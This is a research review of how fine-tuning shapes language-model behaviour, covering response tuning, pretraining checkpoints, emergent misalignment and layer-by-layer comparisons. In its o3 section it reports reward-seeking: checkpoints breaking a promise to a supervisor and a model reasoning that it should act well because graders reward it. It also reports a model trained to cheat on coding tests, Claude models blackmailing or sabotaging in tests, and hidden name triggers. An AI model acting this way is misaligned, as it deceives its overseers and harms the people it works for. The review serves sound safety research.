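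- Change the scores of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. For example, "I" loses 5, the left angle bracket (which begins the template's markers) loses 4, and the exclamation mark gains 1.
- Subtract 1.5 from every token that the response has already used.

Suppose the base model is about to begin its reply to the tiramisu request and has only three plausible first tokens.

| First token | Base probability | Score | Multiplier | New probability |
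|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.50 | −5 | 0.0067 | 0.016 |
| Left angle bracket | 0.30 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.026 |
| "Tiramisu" | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.958 |

The base model would most likely have started with "I", which Hewitt and colleagues found often led to a mistaken refusal. With the rules it almost certainly starts with "Tiramisu", although no rule mentions desserts. The end-of-sequence rule works the same way. If the base model gives that token a probability of 0.002 after 100 tokens, its score of 6 multiplies this by about 403. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the token's probability is about 0.45 if no other rule applies.

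With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4 per cent of comparisons with its instruction-tuned version, slightly more than it won after training on maths. The win rate fell to 10.4 per cent without the end-of-sequence rule, 14.3 per cent without the repetition rule, and 16.3 per cent without the changes to particular tokens.

The rules don't depend on what the user asked, so anything relevant in the answers must come from the base model. This only partly supports the elicitation account, because the model still lost about three quarters of its comparisons. Hewitt and colleagues also chose the rules by looking at the base model's mistakes, while training has to produce a suitable change without that help.

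A rule of this kind could add the cookery sentence to every answer by making "Check" very likely wherever the model would otherwise stop, but it couldn't add the sentence only to cookery answers, because it doesn't take the subject into account. Evidence that a simple change is enough for broad instruction following therefore doesn't show that a simple change is enough for a conditional rule.

### Instructions stripped of their meaning

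Before these experiments, Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, had removed most of the meaning from training instructions. They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on hundreds of language tasks, each with a written definition and worked examples, and tested it on 119 new tasks. They cut the definition down to a list of allowed answers for classification tasks and deleted it for most others. The resulting models scored almost as well as models with full definitions.

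Much of the improvement in classification came from learning to give an allowed answer. After training on one example per task, the model's share of valid labels rose from 27 to 97 per cent and its accuracy rose from about 13 to 43 per cent, close to the 42.6 per cent achieved by guessing at random among the valid labels. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52 per cent, so further training taught the model more than the format.

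Kung and Peng concluded that the gains from instruction tuning may come from superficial patterns. One weakness is that the prompts without a task definition still contained two worked examples, from which the model could have worked out the task. In a separate experiment, using incorrect worked examples during training did little harm when there were at most 50 training examples per task, but using them at test time lowered every model's scores.

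The conclusion also fits some models better than others. Alpaca-7B had been trained on 52,000 varied requests, and Kung and Peng tested it on their tasks without further training. Removing the task definitions lowered its score on tasks with free-text answers from 44.4 to 34.8, so it was using them. Kung and Peng note that pretrained models may already understand instructions to some degree, but they did not study this. Hewitt and colleagues' results suggest that this existing understanding is a large part of the explanation for larger models. A model may need to learn only the form of an answer because it can already supply the content.

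For a researcher tracing a rule, this older study's most useful lesson is to score format and ability separately. T0, another instruction-tuned model, gave the right label on 34 per cent of the classification tests, but scored 51 per cent when Kung and Peng restricted it to valid labels.

### Instructions in the pretraining data

Instruction data in pretraining could explain many of these results, so Hewitt and colleagues included OLMo. It gave similar results, which weakens that explanation for models of that period. Still, An and colleagues point out that ordinary web text includes question-and-answer threads, from which a model could learn how requests and responses go together.

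The objection is harder to dismiss for newer models. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes two runs of 50,000 steps from the same pretraining checkpoint, identical except that one used 7 per cent instruction data. That run ended about 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with comparable gains in maths and coding. The instruction data may have taught the model knowledge or mainly given it practice with questions. In either case, anyone comparing the two as "base models" would overlook that they had different amounts of instruction training.

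*FineInstructions* (2026) goes much further and turns whole pretraining collections into instructions with answers, about three pairs per document. One of the resulting datasets has roughly 300 billion tokens, all formatted with the labels "Instruction" and "Answer". A model pretrained on it is still a base model in the sense that it has not been fine-tuned, but response tuning that model would not show whether ordinary text teaches a model to answer requests.

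Pretraining a model only on old text allows a cleaner test. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe pretraining a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They fine-tuned it on requests and answers derived from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works, then used DPO with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. During DPO, its average instruction-following rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.

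So a model can learn to hold a conversation without chatbot transcripts in its pretraining data. But the low rating at the start of DPO may mean that fine-tuning on paired examples achieves less when the base model wasn't trained on web text. The rating may also reflect the judge's bias toward modern writing, or the poor scans that supplied much of the text. Some later text also got past the date filter, and the final stage of tuning used conversations with another Claude model.

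Levine and colleagues haven't reported a response-tuning experiment, but their released models make one possible. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page, these include the base model, trained on old text, and one trained on modern web text with the same architecture and training compute. If response tuning worked as well on the old-text model as on the modern one, the objection would be much weaker.

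### Fine-tuning from successive pretraining checkpoints

Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, also studied what pretraining contributes, by fine-tuning eight OLMo-1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining in the same way. They trained a separate copy of each checkpoint on each of several tasks, using 6,000 examples per task, and another copy on the Tülu instruction collection. They then compared every tuned copy with its untuned checkpoint, whose prompt included four worked examples.

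On some tests, such as HellaSwag, where the model chooses a sensible continuation, the untuned model improved during pretraining and fine-tuning added little. On others, such as MNLI, the untuned model never improved. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The last untuned checkpoint scored 33 per cent, no better than guessing, and its tuned version scored 79 per cent.

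Fine-tuning on MNLI also worked better from later checkpoints than from earlier ones, even though the untuned scores were flat. Testing only the untuned checkpoints would have missed this benefit of pretraining. Across all the tasks that the untuned model never learned, the average gain from fine-tuning was 0.06 (on a scale from 0 to 1) at step 1,000, 0.15 at step 18,000 and 0.29 at step 342,000. After that it stayed between 0.26 and 0.30. The paper's text says that earlier checkpoints gained more, but these figures from its appendix show the opposite.

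Sun and Dredze conclude that the model was improving in a way it could not express without fine-tuning. The elicitation account would predict this, but later checkpoints may instead have been better at learning the task from 6,000 examples, without already being able to do it. Repeating the experiment with far fewer examples would help distinguish these explanations. If a late checkpoint reached its full score after a few dozen, it would be hard to argue that those examples had taught it the task from scratch.

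They also varied the wording of the test prompts. Copies from early checkpoints did well only when the prompt had the same layout as the fine-tuning data. Copies from later checkpoints did about as well with a plain instruction in a layout they hadn't trained on. This suggests that pretraining gradually builds the ability to use instructions, while fine-tuning on a task teaches the model that task's answer format.

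Fine-tuning on one task could also make the model worse at others. Scores on tasks such as summarising fell by 61 per cent on average after fine-tuning on classification, where the answer is a short label. As with chess, this shows that not all narrow training produces broad instruction following. The checkpoint experiments used only one small model. Sun and Dredze also didn't repeat the fine-tuning with different seeds, so the small differences between late checkpoints may be noise.

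### Giving successive versions of o3 opposite beliefs

The same design can show why a model behaves as it does, which plain testing often can't. A model trained with reinforcement learning might learn to do what its developers want or to do whatever it thinks its grader rewards. Its behavior looks the same either way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They measured it in four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run trained the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

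The obvious way to test whether a model is seeking reward is to state in the prompt that the grader and the user want different things. Højmark and colleagues found that models could recognise this as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that. Such reasoning makes a reward-seeking model look well behaved.

They therefore changed what the model believed by further training. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one way of writing Python and the user prefers another. The documents describe only these preferences and never show a model acting on them. One copy of each checkpoint trained on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, defines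 the result as

grader gap = rate(grader wants f, user wants the opposite) − rate(grader wants the opposite, user wants f)

where the rate is how often the model's code has feature f. If the first copy uses f in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A conflict between two parties is necessary because, if the documents described only the grader's taste, the model might assume that users shared it.

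Højmark and colleagues repeated this for three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. This required 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gaps in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to documents about anyone's preferences. The trend towards the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

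They then used documents in which honesty conflicts with finishing a task. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a tool it needs to finish its work.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task done | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before the extra training, the late checkpoint broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time. A plain test would have found this, but it would not have shown that changing the checkpoint's belief about the grader could almost eliminate the behaviour. Conversely, a checkpoint that kept its promises in a plain test might do so only because it believed the grader was checking for honesty.

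Percentages can't go below 0 or above 100, so Højmark and colleagues usually compare log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). On that scale the early gap is about 0.7 and the late gap is about 4.2, so the gap's growth is not just a result of where the percentages started.

To check the method, they applied it to models whose tendencies they knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that cheats on coding tests. That version's average grader gap on one feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The method also mostly identified which party three other models had learned to please, although a model trained to please users scored as slightly favouring the grader on three of the four tests.

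The trend in o3 comes from a single training run, and the extra training may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust the documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a gap of zero in a new model could mean that the model hadn't adopted the beliefs. An unfair set of documents could exaggerate the grader's influence overall, but it wouldn't easily explain why that influence grew, since every checkpoint got the same documents.

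A researcher could adapt this design to the cookery rule. In plain tests, the checkpoints from steps 50 and 150 might both add the closing sentence to every cookery answer and to no others. The researcher could then train a copy of each on the same few tax answers that end with the sentence, and measure how often it appears in answers about travel or gardening. If it appeared more often in the copy from step 150, the later checkpoint would more readily learn the sentence as a general habit, despite the identical test results. The researcher would also need to repeat the training with an unrelated ending, in case the later checkpoint simply learns any ending faster.

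## Training on one narrow behaviour, followed step by step

A model trained on the cookery answers might learn to add the closing sentence to cookery answers first and to other answers later, or it might add the sentence everywhere from the start. To find out, researchers have to test the model inside and outside the trained subject at many points in one training run. They have done this most often with harmful training examples, because a harmful habit that spreads is a safety problem. They have rarely followed harmless rules as closely.

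### Emergent misalignment as a stand-in

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code. When they asked the finished model whether it was aligned with human values, it answered "No", and it gave harmful answers to other questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples.

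*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) counts only an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes, that appears on prompts and in content outside the training subject, and that isn't just a loss of capability. This excludes a model that gives more bad medical advice after training on it, because it has simply learned its task, and a model that writes gibberish, because training may have damaged it. Checking these conditions requires a matched copy trained on harmless data, test questions on other subjects and a separate test of capability.

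The setup is the same as in the cookery study, with bad advice in place of the closing sentence. But emergent misalignment is only a partial stand-in for a harmless rule. Most of these experiments start from a chat model that developers have already trained to avoid harm, so fine-tuning may partly undo that training, whereas nobody has trained a model *not* to mention cooking times. Bad advice also has a lot in common with other bad behaviour in the text that models learn from, while a fixed sentence about cooking probably has no similar link to other behaviour.

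*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) suggests that such links strongly affect which behaviours fine-tuning changes. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to show one harmless behaviour, such as calling the owl its favourite animal, only that behaviour became more common. If earlier training had linked it to a second behaviour, the same fine-tuning made both more common. The linking step alone left both behaviours at or near zero, so testing the model before fine-tuning would not have revealed the link.

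### Does the narrow task come first?

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and copies of those models on secure code for comparison. Each run took about 40 steps and produced about eight checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they measured how well the model had learned to write insecure code. They also had it complete 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. In response to that opening, a version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

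Only two of the 12 models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned with both random seeds, and three others did with one seed. In these seven runs, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the task by the last checkpoint at which their completions were not significantly worse than those of the secure-code copies.

That figure depends on how sensitive the test is, and a larger test might show an earlier onset. The runs also varied, and one run of Qwen3-235B had learned only 75 per cent of the task by its last safe checkpoint.

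Schreiber and Goldstein call this order Solve-Then-Generalize. They also saw the opposite order, Generalize-First, on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, truthfulness was already falling at step 3, when the model had learned 6 per cent of the task.

All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned on the sentence-completion test, on average after learning 39 per cent of the task. But some of the test sentences concern people's safety, so part of the effect is the trained behaviour itself rather than a spread to new subjects.

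Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) tested much more often in a workshop study also titled *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and maths examples, using clean, mildly misaligned and strongly misaligned versions of each. They saved and tested a checkpoint every two steps, for a total of 210 to 281 per run. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination (inventing facts) and "evil" (intending harm).

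In the medical runs, the hallucination score began rising at step 2 and the evil score at steps 14 to 16, about 3 to 4 per cent of the way through training. By step 20, the evil score was 31 with the mild data and 47 with the strong data. In the maths runs, the hallucination score rose above 60 while the evil score stayed close to zero. Scores in the clean runs stayed near zero throughout.

Park and colleagues propose hallucination as an early warning, with a lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints. But the onsets they report are only 12 to 14 steps apart, or six to seven checkpoints, so the order is better established than the length of the gap. Hallucination may appear first because bad medical answers contain false claims, which makes inventing facts closer to the trained behaviour than wishing people harm. Coherence also fell by 25 per cent on the medical prompts that tested for evil, so incoherent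 answers may have affected some of the scores.

Park and colleagues' onset at 3 per cent is consistent with Schreiber and Goldstein's 39 per cent for medicine, because the first is a share of training steps and the second is a share of the task learned. A model can learn a lot in its first few steps.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, suggest that the spread of harmful behaviour depends on how similar the test prompts are to the training prompts, which could explain why it spreads sooner from medical advice than from insecure code. They ran 822 chatbot prompts through each model before the harmful fine-tuning and measured how far each prompt's activations lay from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to draw more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was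 −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer of each network, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is for a single prompt. But they also tested the idea by rewriting bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. This reduced misalignment for every model and dataset they tried, by 52.5 per cent on average.

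Their account predicts that misalignment falls when advice is rewritten as code, but not when code is rewritten as advice, which is closer to the test questions. The fall in the second case also conflicts with the paper's introduction, which reports that the same content causes more misalignment as advice than as code. The fall for medical advice rewritten as code is the clearer result, and it fits the influence formula, in which training on one prompt changes the response to another more when the network processes the two similarly.

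### Answer length and turns in the weights

Training sets can also differ in ways unrelated to harm. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that one such difference had produced a striking but misleading result. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 pairs of harmful and safe answers to financial questions. Some runs went from harmful to safe advice and back to harmful, and others started and ended with safe advice. They used LoRA with ranks (inner widths) of 1 and 32.

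Rao and colleagues saved the weights every five steps and tested behaviour at every 25th checkpoint. Each test sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. An answer counted as misaligned if a language model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Eight questions are a small sample of behaviour in general. The test schedule is also unclear, because testing every 25th saved checkpoint would mean one test every 125 steps, yet they report a change by step 5.

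Once the model had been trained on harmful advice, its misalignment dropped after only 40 safe examples and stayed low even when the researchers went back to harmful advice. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When they matched the lengths, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and further harmful training could misalign the model again.

Rao and colleagues don't establish why length mattered so much. Perhaps the model learned to write in the long style of the safe answers and gave fewer harmful answers as a side effect. The cookery study could have the same problem. If the researcher added short answers on other subjects without the closing sentence, the model might learn to put the sentence after long answers instead of after cookery answers.

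They also looked for sudden turns in the path of the weights. According to Rao and colleagues, earlier work by Turner and others had found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour, along with an abrupt change in the LoRA weights. To look for it, they computed

cos(v₍ₜ₋₅₎ − vₜ, v₍ₜ₊₅₎ − vₜ)

where vₜ is the list of adapter weights at step t. The two differences point from the current weights back to where they were five steps earlier and forward to where they will be five steps later. The cosine depends only on the angle between them.

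Suppose there are just two weights, with values (0, 0) at step 95 and (1, 0) at step 100. The backward difference is then (−1, 0).

- If the weights reach (2, 0) at step 105, the forward difference is (1, 0) and the cosine is −1. The path is straight.
- If they reach (1, 1), the forward difference is (0, 1) and the cosine is 0. The path has turned at a right angle.
- If they return to (0, 0), both differences are (−1, 0) and the cosine is +1. The path has reversed.

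The measure doesn't account for how far the weights move, so a tiny random change can look like a complete reversal. Rao and colleagues therefore left out steps where the weights had barely moved.

In the rank-1 run that began with harmful advice, the cosine spiked at about step 200, but it did not line up with the misalignment scores. No similar spike appeared in the next two phases. Instead, the path kept turning back and forth, more strongly in later phases, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

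A turn in the weights is therefore a poor substitute for testing behaviour. The evidence against the earlier transition is weaker because it comes from one model and mainly one dataset. Rao and colleagues also compare the spike, which comes from a rank-1 run, with misalignment scores labelled as coming from the rank-32 runs.

### Changing the learning-rate schedule

If a model can learn the same narrow data in several ways, a different learning-rate schedule might lead it to a way that spreads less to other behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. The paper covers 29 schedules, some of which lowered the learning rate smoothly, while some restarted it partway and others raised and lowered it in cycles.

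Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. A large alignment gap within such a pair would suggest that the better run had learned the data more narrowly. The largest gap was 14 points out of 100 on 24 questions about harmful subjects, but 1.5 points on all 320 questions, so most of the apparent advantage was sampling noise. In the larger test, training loss and alignment had a correlation of 0.84, meaning that models that fitted the risky advice better tended to be less aligned elsewhere.

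The result covers only one model, one dataset and LoRA training. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their schedules may not have reached meaningfully different solutions.

Schreiber and Goldstein seem to have had more success with a lower learning rate. When they cut it to 3 per cent of the default, GPT-4o kept 97.7 per cent of its performance on insecure code and lost 76.5 per cent of its misalignment. The two findings are compatible, because a model can perform a task nearly as well at a somewhat higher loss. The lower learning rate may therefore have worked much like stopping early, without leading to a different solution.

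Zhang and colleagues also trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from Stack Exchange. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted ones caused some. Without a harmless comparison set, a researcher could easily attribute all of the misalignment to bad advice.

### Why a general habit can be easier to learn

*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, argues that models become broadly misaligned because this fits the data more easily than learning to misbehave only in one domain. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones. The researchers then tried to produce a model that gave bad advice only on medicine.

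Adding good advice on other subjects didn't work well, because the model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. Removing the broad misalignment completely required diluting the bad advice 1 to 12, and the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

Penalising changes on other subjects did work. The researchers trained the model to minimise

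loss on bad medical advice + λ · KL divergence on other subjects

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when the two are the same. Here the two distributions came from the model in training and the original chat model. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a smaller λ, the model could look just as safe, but misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the changes to its weights, which means it had learned the general habit too weakly for it to show.

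The researchers then compared the narrow and general solutions by scaling each set of weight changes up and down and measuring the loss on the medical data at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss, usually with smaller weight changes. Its loss also rose more slowly when they added random noise to the weights. When they removed the penalty from a narrow model and continued training, the model became broadly misaligned again.

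It seems odd that a model that behaves badly everywhere should fit *medical* data better. Turner, one of the post's two lead authors, suggested in a comment that an imperfect "if medical" filter is costly because the loss punishes confident mistakes. Suppose a narrow model gives the required token a probability of 0.9 on 95 per cent of the examples, but fails to recognise the other 5 per cent as medical and gives it 0.01. Its average loss is

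0.95 × 0.105 + 0.05 × 4.605 ≈ 0.33

A general model that always gives the token a probability of 0.8 has a loss of only 0.22, even though its average probability is lower.

One commenter doubted that the filter would fail, since models are very good at recognising medical questions. Another replied that some cases are unclear, such as a pain in the jaw, which might call for a dentist. A narrow model that is 95 per cent sure a question is medical still has to hedge, which a model that gives bad advice on everything avoids. Nobody in the discussion had tested whether the narrow model did worse on borderline questions, which would be a fairly direct check.

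Another commenter gave a different reason why the difference in loss was unsurprising. The narrow model had to satisfy a second objective, which normally makes a model worse at the first. This is a good objection to the loss comparison, but it applies less to the model's return to general misalignment, which happened after the penalty was removed. By then, however, nothing in the training data favoured the narrow solution, so the experiment mainly shows which way a model drifts without counterexamples.

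Turner's explanation also assumes that "be misaligned" is simple to learn. Commenters pointed out that the real puzzle is why bad medical advice and unrelated bad behaviour should belong to one concept in the network. Li and colleagues doubt that they always do. Training on medical and financial advice changed models' activations in similar ways, but those changes had little in common with the ones from insecure code. The "general" solution may therefore be general only across prompts that resemble requests for advice.

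The most useful comment on harmless rules came from a reader who had trained such models and found it much easier to change a model's style or format everywhere than to teach it an arbitrary condition, such as giving good answers only when the prompt contains a password. This is anecdotal, but it agrees with the toy model of the cookery rule, in which the shared habit came first unless the model already had a strong signal for the condition.

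### Harmless formats and triggers

*Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) provides the clearest evidence about when in training a model learns a harmless format. The researchers used RTE, a dataset in which the model must answer "True" or "False". To separate the format from the task, they shuffled the labels, so a model could learn to answer with one of the two words but not which one was correct. At step 0, the gradient on the shuffled data pointed in almost the same direction as the gradient on the real data, with a cosine close to 1.

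The first update therefore taught the model almost nothing except the format. This doesn't show how many steps the model needed to follow the format reliably. The rule was also unconditional, since every example required one of the two words.

Conditional rules depend heavily on contrasting examples. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied a model that learned to answer in German when the user's name was Michael. They told one copy of Qwen3-8B to write only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up another model's traits from such output if both start from the same weights.

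A second copy fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists, written for users with other names or no name. With these added, the model answered in German on 72 per cent of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael, and on none of the others. Training on the original 5,000 lists for as many steps still produced no German, so the extra training time wasn't the reason.

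Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern with visible content, using archaic bird names from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). In that paper, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4.1 to answer with such names gave it a broad 19th-century persona. When Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 archaic names in answers to a user called Michael, it showed the persona in at most 10 per cent of its answers to him. When they added 20,000 current names in answers to Alice and James, the figure rose to 72 per cent for Michael but stayed low for other users.

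They explain this with a simple regression. Suppose the model predicts the strength of a trait from two signals, one for the task (writing lists) and one for the trigger (the name Michael), and the task signal is three times as strong. If every example has both signals and the trait, the weights a and b must satisfy

3a + b = 1

The solution with the smallest a² + b² is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. An unrelated question from Michael lacks the task signal, so the prediction is only 0.1. Ordinary lists have the task signal but not the trait, so fitting them requires 3a = 0. Then b = 1, and the name alone produces the trait.

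In the cookery study, the task is answering a question and the trigger is the subject of food. The regression gives another reason to include answers about other subjects without the closing sentence. But Clarke and colleagues mostly measured their models at the end of training, so their results don't show whether a model goes through a period of using the trait everywhere.

To check that a model has learned the condition, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, recommend testing it on prompts that are identical except that they lack the trigger. They also recommend checking ordinary conversation. Two of the models they compared each showed a trained quirk about 71 per cent of the time, but one repeated itself when asked ordinary questions.

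A model can also learn a trigger that nobody intended. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* warns that patterns in the training data often become triggers, which can mislead researchers about how far a behaviour has spread. The chat template may be one such trigger. When Betley and colleagues trained base models on insecure code, 58 per cent of answers were misaligned when the template labelled the model's turn "Assistant", but 6 per cent when the label was "User_2". A researcher who tested only the "User_2" label would have concluded that the behaviour had barely spread.

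### Good behaviour that stayed narrow

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training a model to behave well in one kind of situation doesn't reliably improve its behaviour in others, which suggests that general habits aren't always easier to learn. They worked on a problem in Anthropic's Claude models, which sometimes blackmailed or sabotaged people in fictional tests that gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it.

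They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios like the tests, in which the assistant did nothing wrong. This reduced misbehaviour on the tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. Training on answers that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice reduced it to about 3 per cent, and nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1 per cent. But training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, which a developer who tracked only the original tests would have missed.

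One possible reason is that Claude already behaved well in most situations. Learning to recognise this type of scenario may have been enough to fit the new data, and a broader change would have barely reduced the loss. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

They had more success with conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, though these looked quite different from the tests. With 3 million tokens of these conversations, they matched the improvement that had taken about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better in the audits. The improvement depended on a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. When the researchers left out that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, close to the starting rate.

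## Internal differences between a base model and its tuned version

Behavioural tests can show that a habit has spread beyond the subject it was trained on, but not what changed in the network to spread it. Most researchers who have looked inside the network have compared only two models, the base model and its final tuned version. They can see where the two differ, and can move parts of one model into the other to find out which differences affect the output.

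Comparing only the base model with the finished model can't show when their differences arose or in what order. Suppose the cookery model at step 150 differs from its base mainly in layers 10 and 28. Layer 28 may have learned to write the closing sentence by step 30, and layer 10 may have learned to pick out cookery questions by step 100. The changes could also have happened in the opposite order and produced much the same finished model.

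### Decoding a prediction at every layer

For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Both add their results to the hidden state. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the hidden state into a logit for every token in the vocabulary.

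Researchers can apply the output matrix to the hidden state after any layer to get the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. Middle layers may encode information in a form that doesn't suit the output matrix, so some researchers train a small translator for each layer, a method called the tuned lens.

Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, used both methods to measure how late in the network a model settles on its next token. The convergence gap at layer *l* is

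KL(p_l ‖ p_final)

where p_l is the prediction decoded at that layer and p_final is the model's actual output. Suppose a model finally gives "Tiramisu" a probability of 0.9 and "Give" 0.1. If layer 20 gives each of them 0.5, the gap there is 0.51. If layer 28 gives them 0.8 and 0.2, it has fallen to 0.04. After the last layer it is always zero.

### Tuned models settle later

Zhou compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models with roughly 4 to 16 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral, OLMo and DeepSeek families. In every pair, the tuned version stayed further from its final prediction until later in the network.

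Tuned models may show a larger gap only because they end up more confident, which would put their final predictions further from those of earlier layers. Zhou therefore compared only tokens on which the two models' final predictions were about equally confident. On these tokens, the tuned models' gap was still larger in the late layers, by 0.43 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) with direct decoding and 0.76 with the tuned lens. The tuned models' predictions also changed more from one layer to the next, a measure that doesn't involve the final prediction.

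The chat template accounts for a good part of the effect. When Zhou fed both versions the same text, written by the tuned model, the tuned model's late gap was 1.18 nats larger than the base model's with the template and 0.55 larger without it. The difference was smaller on text written by the base model, and it nearly disappeared there (0.03 nats, with an interval from −0.18 to +0.23) once Zhou matched the final predictions, though the matching was less exact in that test. So tuned models may settle late mainly when reading or writing the kind of text they were tuned on.

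*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) reports that the base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B had similar activations on ordinary web text, but different activations in their late layers when given instructions.

To find out which layers cause the delay, Zhou swapped blocks of MLPs between the two versions while keeping the preceding text fixed. Each block covered about 40 per cent of the network, so neighbouring blocks overlapped. The table shows how much each swap changed the average gap, in nats, over the last fifth of the layers. It leaves out the DeepSeek model, which sends different tokens through different MLPs.

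| Exchange | Early block | Middle block | Late block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned MLPs placed in the base model | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.34 |
| Base MLPs placed in the tuned model | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.51 |

The real MLPs raised the gap by 0.327 nats, while random changes of matched size raised it by only 0.003 in the same test. This suggests that the delay in the prediction was not just a result of disturbing late layers, which are close to the output.

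A further check weakened half of this result. When Zhou repeated the swap with more choices of block, putting the tuned model's late MLPs in the base model raised the gap by only 0.07 nats, with an interval that included zero. Putting the base model's late MLPs in the tuned model still lowered the gap by 0.63 nats, but swapping the MLPs just before the late block also lowered it by 0.38 nats. The evidence that a tuned model needs its late MLPs to settle late is therefore stronger than the evidence that those MLPs can cause the delay by themselves.

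The convergence gap doesn't measure instruction following, so Zhou also had the tuned Gemma model write freely with its late MLPs replaced by the base model's. A judge preferred the unaltered model's replies in 94.7 per cent of comparisons on how well they suited an assistant. The altered model met format requirements on 28 of 68 prompts, down from 39. Its scores on small tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, and the reasoning score rose slightly. In this model, the late MLPs seem to matter more for the manner and format of an answer than for its content. Zhou chose Gemma because its late-block effects were among the largest, so other models may be affected less.

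### How much late layers depend on early ones

If replacing the late layers removes a behaviour, the behaviour may be located in those layers, or it may also depend on how tuning changed the signals they receive from earlier layers. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, separated these possibilities by splitting each network at about 60 per cent of its depth and running all four combinations of base or tuned early layers with base or tuned late layers.

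Each test used the first position where the two original models preferred different tokens. The score Y was the logit of the tuned model's token minus that of the base model's token. Zhou then calculated

Δ_base = Y(base early, tuned late) − Y(base early, base late)

Δ_tuned = Y(tuned early, tuned late) − Y(tuned early, base late)

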